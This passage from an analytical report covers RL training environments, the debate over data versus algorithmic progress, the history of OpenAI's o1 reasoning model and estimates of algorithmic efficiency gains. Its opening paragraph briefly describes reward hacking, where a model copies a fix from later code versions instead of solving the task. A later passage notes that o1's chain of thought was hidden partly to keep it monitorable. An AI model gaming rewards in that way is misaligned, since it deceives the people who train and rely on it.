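The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. In a badly prepared repository, for example, a model can look up later versions of the code and copy the fix. Preventing this takes many rounds of revision. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to build, and one company estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each, so a lab that saves money on a faulty task can lose more than that in wasted compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments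 and RL for Science* gives a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website. Barber and Denain heard a figure of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

Compute still costs far more than environments. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite, while OpenAI's research and development compute for 2026 was projected to cost about $19 billion. Environments matter nonetheless, because much of the reinforcement learning compute would achieve nothing without suitable tasks.

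### Whether algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

Millidge (2025) makes the strongest claim for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. The argument starts from the fact that forecasters label all progress not due to compute "algorithmic progress", which therefore includes any improvement in data. Epoch AI acknowledges in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the term is "probably a bit of a misnomer" for this reason.

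Millidge argues that few purely algorithmic changes had a large effect between 2022 and 2024. The main exceptions, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and midtraining, both depend on their data. Yet models improved a great deal at the same size and compute. Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, although the two have nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, and Qwen3 from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions that resemble the benchmarks. Spending on data is further evidence of its importance. Scale AI and Surge AI each earned about $1 billion a year, which Millidge believes came mostly from labelling data for large labs.

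Millidge presents this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison is weaker than it looks, because Qwen3 also had a much larger dataset, and so used more training compute, and Alibaba added reinforcement learning for reasoning. The data could also raise benchmark scores more than general ability if its makers aim it at the benchmarks. Millidge partly accepts this, saying that Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008.

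Against this view, researchers who tested changes in architecture and scaling could account for all but about a factor of three of the estimated gain in pretraining efficiency from 2012 to 2023, which seems to leave little room for data. But such studies measure efficiency by the loss on fixed text, whereas Millidge's claim concerns benchmark scores, and better data can improve one while worsening the other.

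Suppose the fixed text is 90% forum posts and 10% mathematics. A model trained on ordinary web pages has a loss of 3.0 on the posts and 2.0 on the mathematics, for an average of 2.90. A second model, trained with more mathematics and fewer posts, has losses of 3.1 and 1.5. Its average is 2.94, which is slightly worse, although it would do much better on a mathematics exam. Loss is a good way to compare architectures trained on the same data, but it can miss most of the benefit of changing the data. A benchmark can overstate that benefit when the new data resembles the test.

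Millidge proposed training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, using one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

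The measured joint gain from data and models was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with about 44-fold if the two gains were independent in terms of compute. Counting data first attributes a factor of 12 to data and about 1.25 to the models, while counting the models first attributes 3.7 to them and about 4 to data. Data contributes more in both cases, but the margin depends almost entirely on the order.

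The experiment was also tiny. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, while pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 330,000 times as many. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that careful filtering helps small models more, and that the most valuable work on models may have been the work that kept very large training runs stable, whose value a small run cannot show. The datasets were mostly selected from the same web crawl and left out synthetic data. The evidence therefore supports Millidge's claim well for small-scale pretraining judged by benchmarks, but much less for the largest models.

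### From environments back into pretraining

Developers increasingly reuse the results of reinforcement learning as training text. Barber and Denain report that labs use successful attempts at tasks as examples in midtraining. SemiAnalysis describes labs keeping the logs of earlier runs for the same purpose. In the September podcast, Millidge estimated that midtraining on large amounts of synthetic reasoning data takes a model about 80% of the way to the state it reaches after reinforcement learning.

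If that is roughly right, it complicates the debate over elicitation. A base model from 2026 may have learned from chains of thought that an earlier model produced during reinforcement learning, so finding that it can already reason would not show that it learned to from ordinary human text.

### Skills without their own environment

Nobody can build a training environment for every task, so it matters how far trained skills carry over to other tasks. Skills learned from the small fine-tuning sets carried over quite well. LIMO contained no problems in Chinese, but training on it raised the Qwen model's score on China's graduate entrance exam from 48.2% to 73.4%, and on GPQA Diamond from 48.0% to 66.7%. These were still exam questions with definite answers. A more distant example is OpenAI's o3, which can work out where someone took a photograph, although OpenAI did not explicitly train it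 to, according to Patel and AJ.

The founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that skills learned from them transfer less well than those learned from other kinds of task. Demand has been moving towards tasks based on office work, such as updating customer records and building spreadsheets. This suggests that labs don't expect training on mathematics and code alone to teach models to do such work.

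In 2025, Millidge slightly lengthened their forecast for general AI, taking the need for so many hand-built environments as a sign that models still lacked some central ability to learn. By September 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Millidge thought models were unlikely to stay good only at what people had put into a benchmark or an environment, because reinforcement learning was already producing some wider generalisation. Schulman was more cautious, saying that each new model impresses people at first but starts to seem dumb after a month or so of use, and that work stalls wherever the model's judgement is poor or it can't check itself well enough.

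## How researchers came to bet on reasoning models

By the end of 2022, the main ingredients of a reasoning model were public, and several companies had enough chips to combine them. OpenAI was the first to do so at large scale. People who worked on o1 mostly attribute this to the company's willingness to choose a direction and stick with it, but nearly all of them said so after the choice had succeeded.

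### Judgement, luck and execution

Research judgement means choosing well before the results are known, and it is easy to confuse with other reasons for success. A group can also succeed by picking the right idea by luck, by carrying out the same idea as everyone else but better, or by having enough compute to try nearly everything, in which case choosing well hardly matters.

Suppose one of ten ideas works and each lab has the resources to test only one. A lab that chooses at random succeeds 10% of the time, and a lab with good judgement succeeds, say, 50% of the time. If an observer names a lab in advance and it succeeds, the odds that it has good judgement rise fivefold. But if 20 labs all choose at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9²⁰), so an observer who waits to see which lab succeeds will usually have one to study, even if no lab has good judgement.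 A lab with the resources to test five of the ten ideas also succeeds 50% of the time, even if it chooses them at random.

Better evidence of research judgement would be a choice that a group made before the results were known, that required giving up something else it wanted, and that others with similar resources and the same information did not make. The reason for the choice matters too, because if an idea succeeds for reasons its backers did not have in mind, part of the success was luck.

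### OpenAI's route to o1

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gives the earliest starting date. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he recalls that OpenAI was beginning to experiment with inference compute in 2020, just after training GPT-3, and began serious work on reasoning in 2021.

Giambattista Parascandolo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning, showed slides from that period at an OpenAI event in October 2024. In one example, a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo told it to think first, it added 203 and 119 and got the correct answer, 322. In another example, GPT-3 had to count the objects in a long list. It gave the right number a probability of only 2%, but reached that number when it went through the list step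 by step. Parascandolo picked these slides after o1 had succeeded, so they may make the early work look more promising than it was. They still show what someone at OpenAI was testing in 2021, months before Kojima and colleagues published "Let's think step by step".

Prompting alone produced chains of thought that were unreliable and could not run for long. Copying human reasoning was also difficult, because people seldom write down their inner monologue. Parascandolo says many people hoped reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own way of reasoning.

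In 2021 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, started a related project called GPT-Zero to give a language model more time and compute for each answer, The Decoder reported in November 2023, citing The Information. Noam Brown, then at Meta, discussed the subject with Sutskever in late 2021. Brown told Latent Space that the two agreed larger pretraining runs would become unaffordable before they led to superintelligence, and that models therefore needed a general way to reason. Brown expected this to take a long time, while Sutskever thought it might not be that hard, and Brown now says Sutskever was right.

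The first results that persuaded OpenAI's leaders seem to have come in mid-2023. Pachocki (2026), writing three years later in *An Alien Mind*, describes a project called RLSlow, whose results gave the team confidence that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague, Szymon Sidor, spent that night at the office trying to take in what the results meant. Brown, who joined OpenAI in 2023, found the evidence conclusive only that October or November, and remembers the change as gradual in many ways. Ashvin Nair, another researcher on o1, similarly says in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) that progress felt smooth inside the company even when outsiders saw leaps.

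Nair says a fairly small model attracted more resources. After reinforcement learning, it wrote unusually accurate chains of thought and reached mathematics scores that would otherwise have required much more pretraining. It did not clearly beat the best existing models, so its importance depended on what people expected at a larger scale.

Hunter Lightman had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, partly by building specialised systems. He told Sequoia Capital that, after various fixes, a model trained with the new method scored higher than all of those systems. Its chains of thought also looked different. When it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong, went back and tried another path. Lightman had doubted that a model trained to predict the next token would ever do this. Brown and others had been discussing how to build in such behaviour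 when they decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and the behaviour appeared without any special design.

### The Q* reports

Press reports from November 2023, ten months before o1 appeared, provide a partial check on these memories. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that staff had written a letter to the board about a powerful discovery before the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. An excerpt of the report, posted on OODA Loop, describes a model called Q* that had solved certain mathematics problems when given "vast computing resources". It performed only at grade-school level, but researchers were very optimistic about it. Reuters could not verify these abilities, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received the letter.

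The Q* reports probably describe the same line of work as RLSlow. The Decoder named Pachocki and Sidor as the researchers behind Q*. In a later article on Jerry Tworek, who led the o1 project, it reported that the approach was known as Q-Star and Strawberry before it became o1. Pachocki's essay does not mention Q*, so the link to RLSlow is an inference from the names and dates.

Q*'s modest math ability fits Nair's account. GPT-4 had scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, so solving school problems could have impressed people at OpenAI only because of how it was done, in this case by a small model that learned through reinforcement learning. Whatever happened with the letter, the reports show that some researchers were optimistic before any public success justified it.

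### Moving people and chips

OpenAI then had to decide how much to invest. Brown told Latent Space that compute was scarcer in 2023 than it is now and mostly went into larger pretraining runs, so scaling up the new method meant taking resources from other work. Colleagues argued about how much the results mattered and whether they would carry over to other tasks. Brown calls the decision very controversial and says it made some people unhappy.

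The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already merged its Code Gen and Math Gen teams into a group working on reasoning. Nair had joined Code Gen in September 2022 to work on tool use and programming competitions. OpenAI's credits for o1 list 21 foundational contributors and seven leaders. Nair estimates that 50 to 100 people contributed to o1 in all, and that the number had grown to about 300 by the time o3 became a product.

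The list of foundational contributors also shows that OpenAI had brought together researchers behind much of the earlier work. Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju had trained the 2021 verifier for school problems, and Lightman had worked on grading individual steps. Google had published one of the key ideas, chain-of-thought prompting, but Jason Wei, who led that work, later moved to OpenAI.

OpenAI's decision meets some of the conditions for evidence of judgement. It required a real sacrifice, people inside the company opposed it, and no other large lab is known to have made the same commitment by then. But by late 2023, OpenAI's leaders had seen private results that their rivals had not. A rival with the same evidence might have made the same decision, so the companies differed at that point partly in what they knew.

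The choices made in 2021 are better evidence of foresight, because there were few results to rely on. But those choices set a direction, not a method. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the leadership was convinced something along these lines had to work and kept investing, although much of the research failed and the path was never clear. The method that worked came partly from trying a simple baseline, which is good research practice but doesn't require foresight.

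According to Brown, many of the researchers saw reinforcement learning mainly as a way to learn more from limited data, because they expected to run out of text before they ran out of compute. It did use data more efficiently, but Brown thinks it was also equivalent to a very large increase in compute. Their judgement led them to the right problem, but they had not been looking for some of the benefits they found.

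### Why it did not happen in 2022

Researchers and outside observers were already discussing reinforcement learning on chains of thought in 2022. Developers were also using reinforcement learning to make language models follow instructions, so applying it to chains of thought was a fairly obvious idea. There are four common explanations for the delay.

The most popular explanation is that base models were too weak. Nair says the approach started to work once pretraining was good enough, and DeepSeek's early trials on small models failed. But the best models of 2022 already produced enough correct answers to learn from. Minerva solved a third of the problems in MATH that summer, and PaLM solved more than half of those in GSM8K.

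Having enough correct answers is evidently not sufficient, since DeepSeekMath gained only about five points on MATH from reinforcement learning in early 2024. The earlier models were also limited by how much text they could handle. GPT-3 and PaLM worked with at most 2,048 tokens at a time, including the question, while R1-Zero's answers could be at least 16 times as long. A model can't learn to abandon a failed approach and start again if it has no room to do so. Moonshot's researchers named training on long contexts and a better rule for updating the parameters as the two key ingredients of their reasoning model Kimi k1.5.

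Brown thinks smarter base models are only part of the explanation. Models also became faster, which shortened each experiment, and later projects could use tools and results from the earlier ones.

Engineering is another explanation for how long o1 took. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that researchers from universities are often surprised by how much of OpenAI's work is engineering, because it means running new algorithms on new systems at a scale nobody has tried. None of the accounts describes a system that kept failing, so there is little direct evidence that unstable infrastructure held up o1. There is better evidence that simple ideas took a long time to implement. McGrew says OpenAI knew while training o1 that the model should be able to use tools within its chain of thought, but this was difficult to build and had to wait for o3, seven months after o1-preview. Nair spent about a year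 running experiments on how the settings for reinforcement learning should change with scale.

Difficult engineering also makes failures hard to interpret. When a training run shows no gain, the idea may be wrong or the code may have a bug. Suppose a lab thinks an idea has a 10% chance of being sound, and that even a sound idea fails in 80% of attempts because of mistakes in the implementation. After three failures, the lab should lower its estimate to about 5%:

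(0.1 × 0.8³) / (0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9) ≈ 0.05

At that point, a lab could reasonably move on. Several labs could have tried the right idea in 2022, failed and said nothing, and the public record would not show it.

Brown recalls that reinforcement learning was fashionable until about 2019, but that many people lost faith in it after GPT-3 succeeded with hardly any. Part of the disappointment was deserved. Nair, who worked on reinforcement learning as a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, thinks the field fooled itself by adding complicated methods with many adjustable settings and tuning them to its benchmarks. Universities rewarded mathematical novelty more than simple methods that worked with more compute. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, even OpenAI refocused a lot of its work, according to Nair. Other companies spent much of 2023 trying to catch up with GPT-4.

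The last explanation is that researchers were missing a trick. If there was one, it was largely to leave out complicated methods and let the chain of thought grow. When o1 came out, many people assumed it relied on something clever, such as a search program. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* that the model was "doing an online search for the user". The open models that followed used simpler methods. Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had no tree search, no second network to predict rewards and no model to grade individual steps. This approach was hard to discover because leaving those things out looked like giving up on the problem.

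These explanations apply to different periods. Short contexts and weaker base models probably ruled out anything like o1 in 2021 and made it difficult in 2022. From mid-2023, OpenAI had a method that worked on a small scale, and engineering probably accounts for much of the 14 months or so before o1's release. Neither technical limits nor engineering time explains well why companies with models close to GPT-4 had nothing similar to show in the summer of 2024. A better explanation is that their attention was elsewhere and they didn't know the method would work.

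### What o1 told rivals

Other developers followed very quickly.

| Model | Developer | First public release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

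DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day, with similar methods and similar scores on the AIME (79.8% and 77.5%). Historians of science often conclude from simultaneous discoveries that the discovery was due to happen and no individual was essential, but this reasoning holds only if the groups worked independently. These models all came after o1, so their developers may have arrived at similar methods because OpenAI had shown them which direction to take.

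Besides publishing the two charts of o1's accuracy, OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the method and printed several complete chains of thought. In one, o1 deciphers a coded message. It tries anagrams and letter substitutions, rejects them, and eventually finds that each pair of coded letters averages, by position in the alphabet, to one letter of the message. This showed competitors what a successful chain of thought looked like, including its length and false starts.

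OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid any pressure to train the model to write acceptable-looking thoughts, so that researchers could monitor its real ones. He says preventing distillation was secondary. When Sequoia Capital asked about the competitive reason shortly after the release, Brown compared the decision to keeping a model's parameters secret. Hiding the chain gave limited protection. Within about ten weeks, some researchers were prompting o1 to write out long solutions and training their own models on them.

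The most valuable disclosure was probably that the method worked at all. The lab that gave up after three failures did so because it had started with only 10% confidence in the idea. If it had seen o1 and started at 95%, it would still have been about 91% confident after the same failures, and would have looked for the bug instead of moving on. An announcement can therefore speed up rivals a great deal without revealing any technique.

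One of Brown's anecdotes supports this. A researcher who knew about the reasoning work left OpenAI for a competing lab before o1 came out, believing that colleagues were overrating the work. After OpenAI announced o1, the new lab changed its whole research agenda, and the researcher reconsidered. The story is second-hand and Brown doesn't name anyone, but if it is accurate, it took other people's reaction to o1 to convince someone who already knew about the project.

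The press had also given hints well before the release. The Q* reports had mentioned mathematics and large amounts of compute, and The Decoder's article described spending more compute on each answer. Two days before o1-preview came out, *OpenAI’s ‘Strawberry’ AI* (Buntz, 2024) relayed a report that OpenAI would soon release a model built for reasoning. Some rivals may have started work because of these hints, which would help explain how DeepSeek had a preview ready in ten weeks.

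DeepSeek had published its own method, GRPO, seven months before o1. It still had to replace the trained reward model with a fixed check, move to a much stronger base model and allow much longer answers. DeepSeek might have taken these steps without o1, although it also spent time on tree search and step grading.

Getting models to reason step by step is a clearer case of independent discovery. Parascandolo was telling GPT-3 to think step by step in 2021, while groups at Google and elsewhere were developing the scratchpad and chain-of-thought prompting. Nobody outside OpenAI had seen Parascandolo's slides, so this step toward reasoning models evidently didn't depend on any one person or company.

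Researchers move even between the large labs, and can take ideas with them. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that one member of an early OpenAI project on computer use went to Anthropic, while another stayed and developed Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent. The two companies later released similar products that originated in that project. Nair says the main labs have converged on similar forms of reinforcement learning, which could mean that one approach is best or that the same people and ideas have spread between them.

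OpenAI's judgement probably brought the first strong reasoning model forward, but another lab would probably have built one eventually. By 2024, several groups were close to the solution, and the method was simple enough for them to reproduce within months. Any estimate of how much earlier the model came is a guess, but a year or two seems more likely than ten. Brown's poker research shows that a useful idea can be neglected for many years when few people expect much from it, so the wait could have been longer if every lab had kept putting its compute into pretraining.

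### Memory after success

In interviews, successful researchers make good decisions look easier than they were. McGrew says OpenAI's roadmap was "fairly obvious internally" in 2020, once GPT-3 was trained. Other people at the company remember much more doubt. Lightman was convinced only after seeing the results. Ilge Akkaya, who joined OpenAI five years before o1, originally thought robotics was the way to general AI, and told Sequoia Capital that the reasoning approach was not obvious "for the longest time". Brown describes long debates about what should come after larger pretraining runs.

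McGrew may be remembering the parts of the plan that worked. A roadmap from 2020 that listed larger models, images, computer use and more thinking time would look prophetic now, because all of them arrived. Judging how good it was would also require knowing what else it listed and how much compute it assigned to each item.

Success also changes how people describe earlier failures. A Latent Space interviewer asked Brown why Sutskever's first attempt at reasoning had not worked. Brown objected that in many ways it had worked, because later work built on it, although it did not lead to a reasoning model. He may be right, but if o1 had failed, people would probably call the same project a dead end.

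OpenAI's history shows that its leaders' conviction was, by itself, a poor guide to which research would pay off. Pachocki writes that around 2017 the company saw consistent gains from scale in several projects and decided to concentrate on a few directions that could use much more compute. The projects included training programs through self-play, robotics, and language modelling with neural networks. The language work led to GPT. The same leaders also had conviction about robotics, but years of work on it, including teaching a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, produced no comparable result.

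Pachocki gives judgement a smaller role than most of the other insiders do. In the essay, he treats new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling" and observes that important ones tend to come from places with a lot of compute. The order of events only partly supports this. Google had at least as much compute as OpenAI, as well as PaLM, Minerva and the researchers behind AlphaGo, but released a reasoning model three months after OpenAI did. DeepSeek had far less compute and released its full model only weeks after Google's. Access to compute may be necessary for finding such methods at the frontier, but it did not determine who first found the method behind reasoning models.

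The best way to measure a lab's judgement would be to list every project it seriously considered, including those it rejected, and compare its choices with the results. The large labs have not published such records. Comparing labs may also be getting harder, because if they all make the same bet, nobody can tell from the outcome which of them chose well. After leaving OpenAI, Tworek complained that all the major companies were developing nearly identical technology and pushing researchers towards short-term wins, according to The Decoder.

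## Measuring the contributions of compute and algorithms

Nobody has measured how much research judgement contributed to reasoning models, but several groups have tried to measure what compute and better methods contributed to language models in general. They agree that methods have improved quickly, but their estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude. Most estimates also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but recent experiments contradict this.

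### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual unit is compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement in method as an amount of compute. If C_old and C_new are the amounts of compute that an old and a new method need to reach the same performance, the gain is:

G = C_old / C_new

If the old method needs 8 × 10²² operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2 × 10²², the gain is a factor of 4. A developer can then reach the same loss with a quarter of the compute, or use the original amount to get a model that would have needed four times as much under the old method. Researchers call actual compute multiplied by the gain "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth from better chips, higher spending and better algorithms, and estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

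Multiplying the factors like this treats the gain as a fixed number. Suppose instead that loss falls as C^−0.05 under the old method and as C^−0.06 under the new one, and that the two methods do equally well at 10²⁰ operations. They reach the same loss when:

(C_old / 10²⁰)^0.05 = (C_new / 10²⁰)^0.06

Solving for C_old and dividing by C_new gives:

G = (C_new / 10²⁰)^0.2

The new method saves no compute at 10²⁰ operations, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 at 10²² and 6.3 at 10²⁴. The gain therefore grows about sixfold when compute increases 10,000-fold, with no change to the method. At 10¹⁸ operations, the new method is worse than the old one, so a researcher who could run only small experiments would reject it. The exponent of 0.2 applies to C_new, the compute spent under the new method. If the gain is measured for a fixed amount of compute under the old method, the exponent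 is 1/6.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. They measured performance by the loss on three standard collections of text. Their formula adapts the one from Hoffmann and colleagues by letting the effective number of parameters and tokens grow with the calendar year:

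L = A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

In the formula, Y is the year a model came out and Y₀ is a reference year. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters and training tokens, the difference counts as algorithmic progress, whose rates are *a* and *b*.

On this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best gave a median of 7.8 months with a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6. Progress at about this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, though later papers usually give the period as 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023.

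Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. Their formula also cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

Another problem, raised in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025), is that labs decide how much to scale up partly based on how well their methods work. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, a statistical fit attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If labs with good methods feel less need to scale up, the fit overestimates it. In a simulation where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

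Whitfill suspects that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues overestimated how fast compute requirements fall, because their fitted exponent for data was about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. Taken at face value, this gap would make their estimated rate about nine times too high, and compute requirements would halve every six years instead of every eight months. But part of the gap probably arises because they left out the floor on the loss, which lowers the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues, who also fitted a curve without a floor, got only 0.095 for data.

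### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the operation that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and changes to the learning-rate schedule by a factor of less than 1.05. The largest reduction from a change within the Transformer, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it.

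When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, the difference was 1.33-fold, well below the 3.43-fold expected from multiplying the gains in the individual tests. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes, because the other parts were designed to work with the new version.

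Small improvements like these could not add up to anything near 22,000. The researchers then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token at a time. Loss above the floor fell as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and as C^−0.093 for the Transformer. The Transformer's gain was about 6 at a loss of 5.3 and 26 at a loss of 4.4. These exponents imply that the gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. Chinchilla's rule for balancing parameters and tokens also saves more compute in larger runs.

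In the paper's first version, all the changes together gave a 6,930-fold gain when extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. A revised version lowers the total to 3,360, which raises the unexplained factor from about 3 to about 6.5.

The extrapolation is very long, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ operations to runs of about 10²³. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the revised total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for any particular total, though they are good evidence that the gain depends on scale.

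Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models, each given more compute than the last. All use the same modern design, a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

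The 22,000-fold figure therefore does not isolate the gains from new algorithms. The formula behind it lets efficiency depend on the date but not on compute, which rose almost every year. The Transformer was invented in 2017, but its advantage grew with compute, so the formula could count that growth as new algorithmic progress in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on old collections of text is a poor measure of problem solving, so later studies used benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the approach that Epoch AI used for the ECI. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with one formula:

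score = σ(s × (θ − d))

θ is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The researchers then related capability to training compute, F:

θ = k ln F + b

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the method. To estimate *k*, the researchers used three families of Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each family with the same recipe. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among the best models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute every year.

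The estimate is very sensitive to *k*. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain a year and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, because the less compute helps, the more of the improvement must come from methods. The full range of estimates is 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that *k* is the same for every method and at every scale, but the LSTM experiments suggest it isn't.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, added differences between companies. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. If *y* is the score, corrected for guessing, their formula is:

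ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ C + period + company + model

The period term measures progress that all developers shared, the company term measures a developer's lasting advantage, and the model term is the remainder. Dividing any of these by β converts it into an equivalent increase in compute. β was 0.789 and the period term for the latest models was 0.692, so shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5.

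Differences between companies were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. These factors include the effects of good data and teacher models as well as secret algorithms. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for company and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, which suggests that even experienced developers can't reliably repeat their best results.

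For the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 on the formula's scale. Compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, which alone predicts a gain of 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and company advantage 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute and developer.

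This result is less secure than the others in the study. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, although compute remained the main factor when the researchers dropped such models. More seriously, β is an average over small and large models, and it was only 0.467 for the larger half of the major developers' models. With that value, 5,000 times more compute adds 1.7 instead of 2.9, and the period term for those models corresponds to a gain of about 50 instead of 7.5. These figures are also noisy, since they come from only 61 models, but they would give methods a much larger role at the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written that algorithmic progress dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

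The study also leaves out reasoning models because it had no data on the compute they use for reasoning, so it can't show how much of the improvement since o1 came from methods.

### Unlike things under one name

The table converts the four main estimates to annual rates.

| Study | Measure of performance | Period | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of published models | 2012–2023 | about 3 |
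| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss in small experiments, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | to 2025 | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | 2022–2025 | about 3.5 |

Other estimates are higher, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a published range of 3 to 60 times a year. The disagreement matters for forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI systems doing AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips, and found that the rate of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty.

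The agreement among estimates near 3 should not increase confidence in them. Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that some well-known figures agree only by coincidence, because one concerns the compute needed to train a model and another the cost of running it.

Byrnes divides "algorithmic progress" into five kinds of change: better learning algorithms, techniques for handling longer texts, software tuned to particular hardware, better data, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning. He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved compute efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Tuning has a limit, since a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. Its gains can also be counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and difficulties in connecting them cut utilisation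 from 60% to 40%. If engineers restore it to 60%, the company could report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an estimate that counts the new chips at 60% utilisation already includes that gain.

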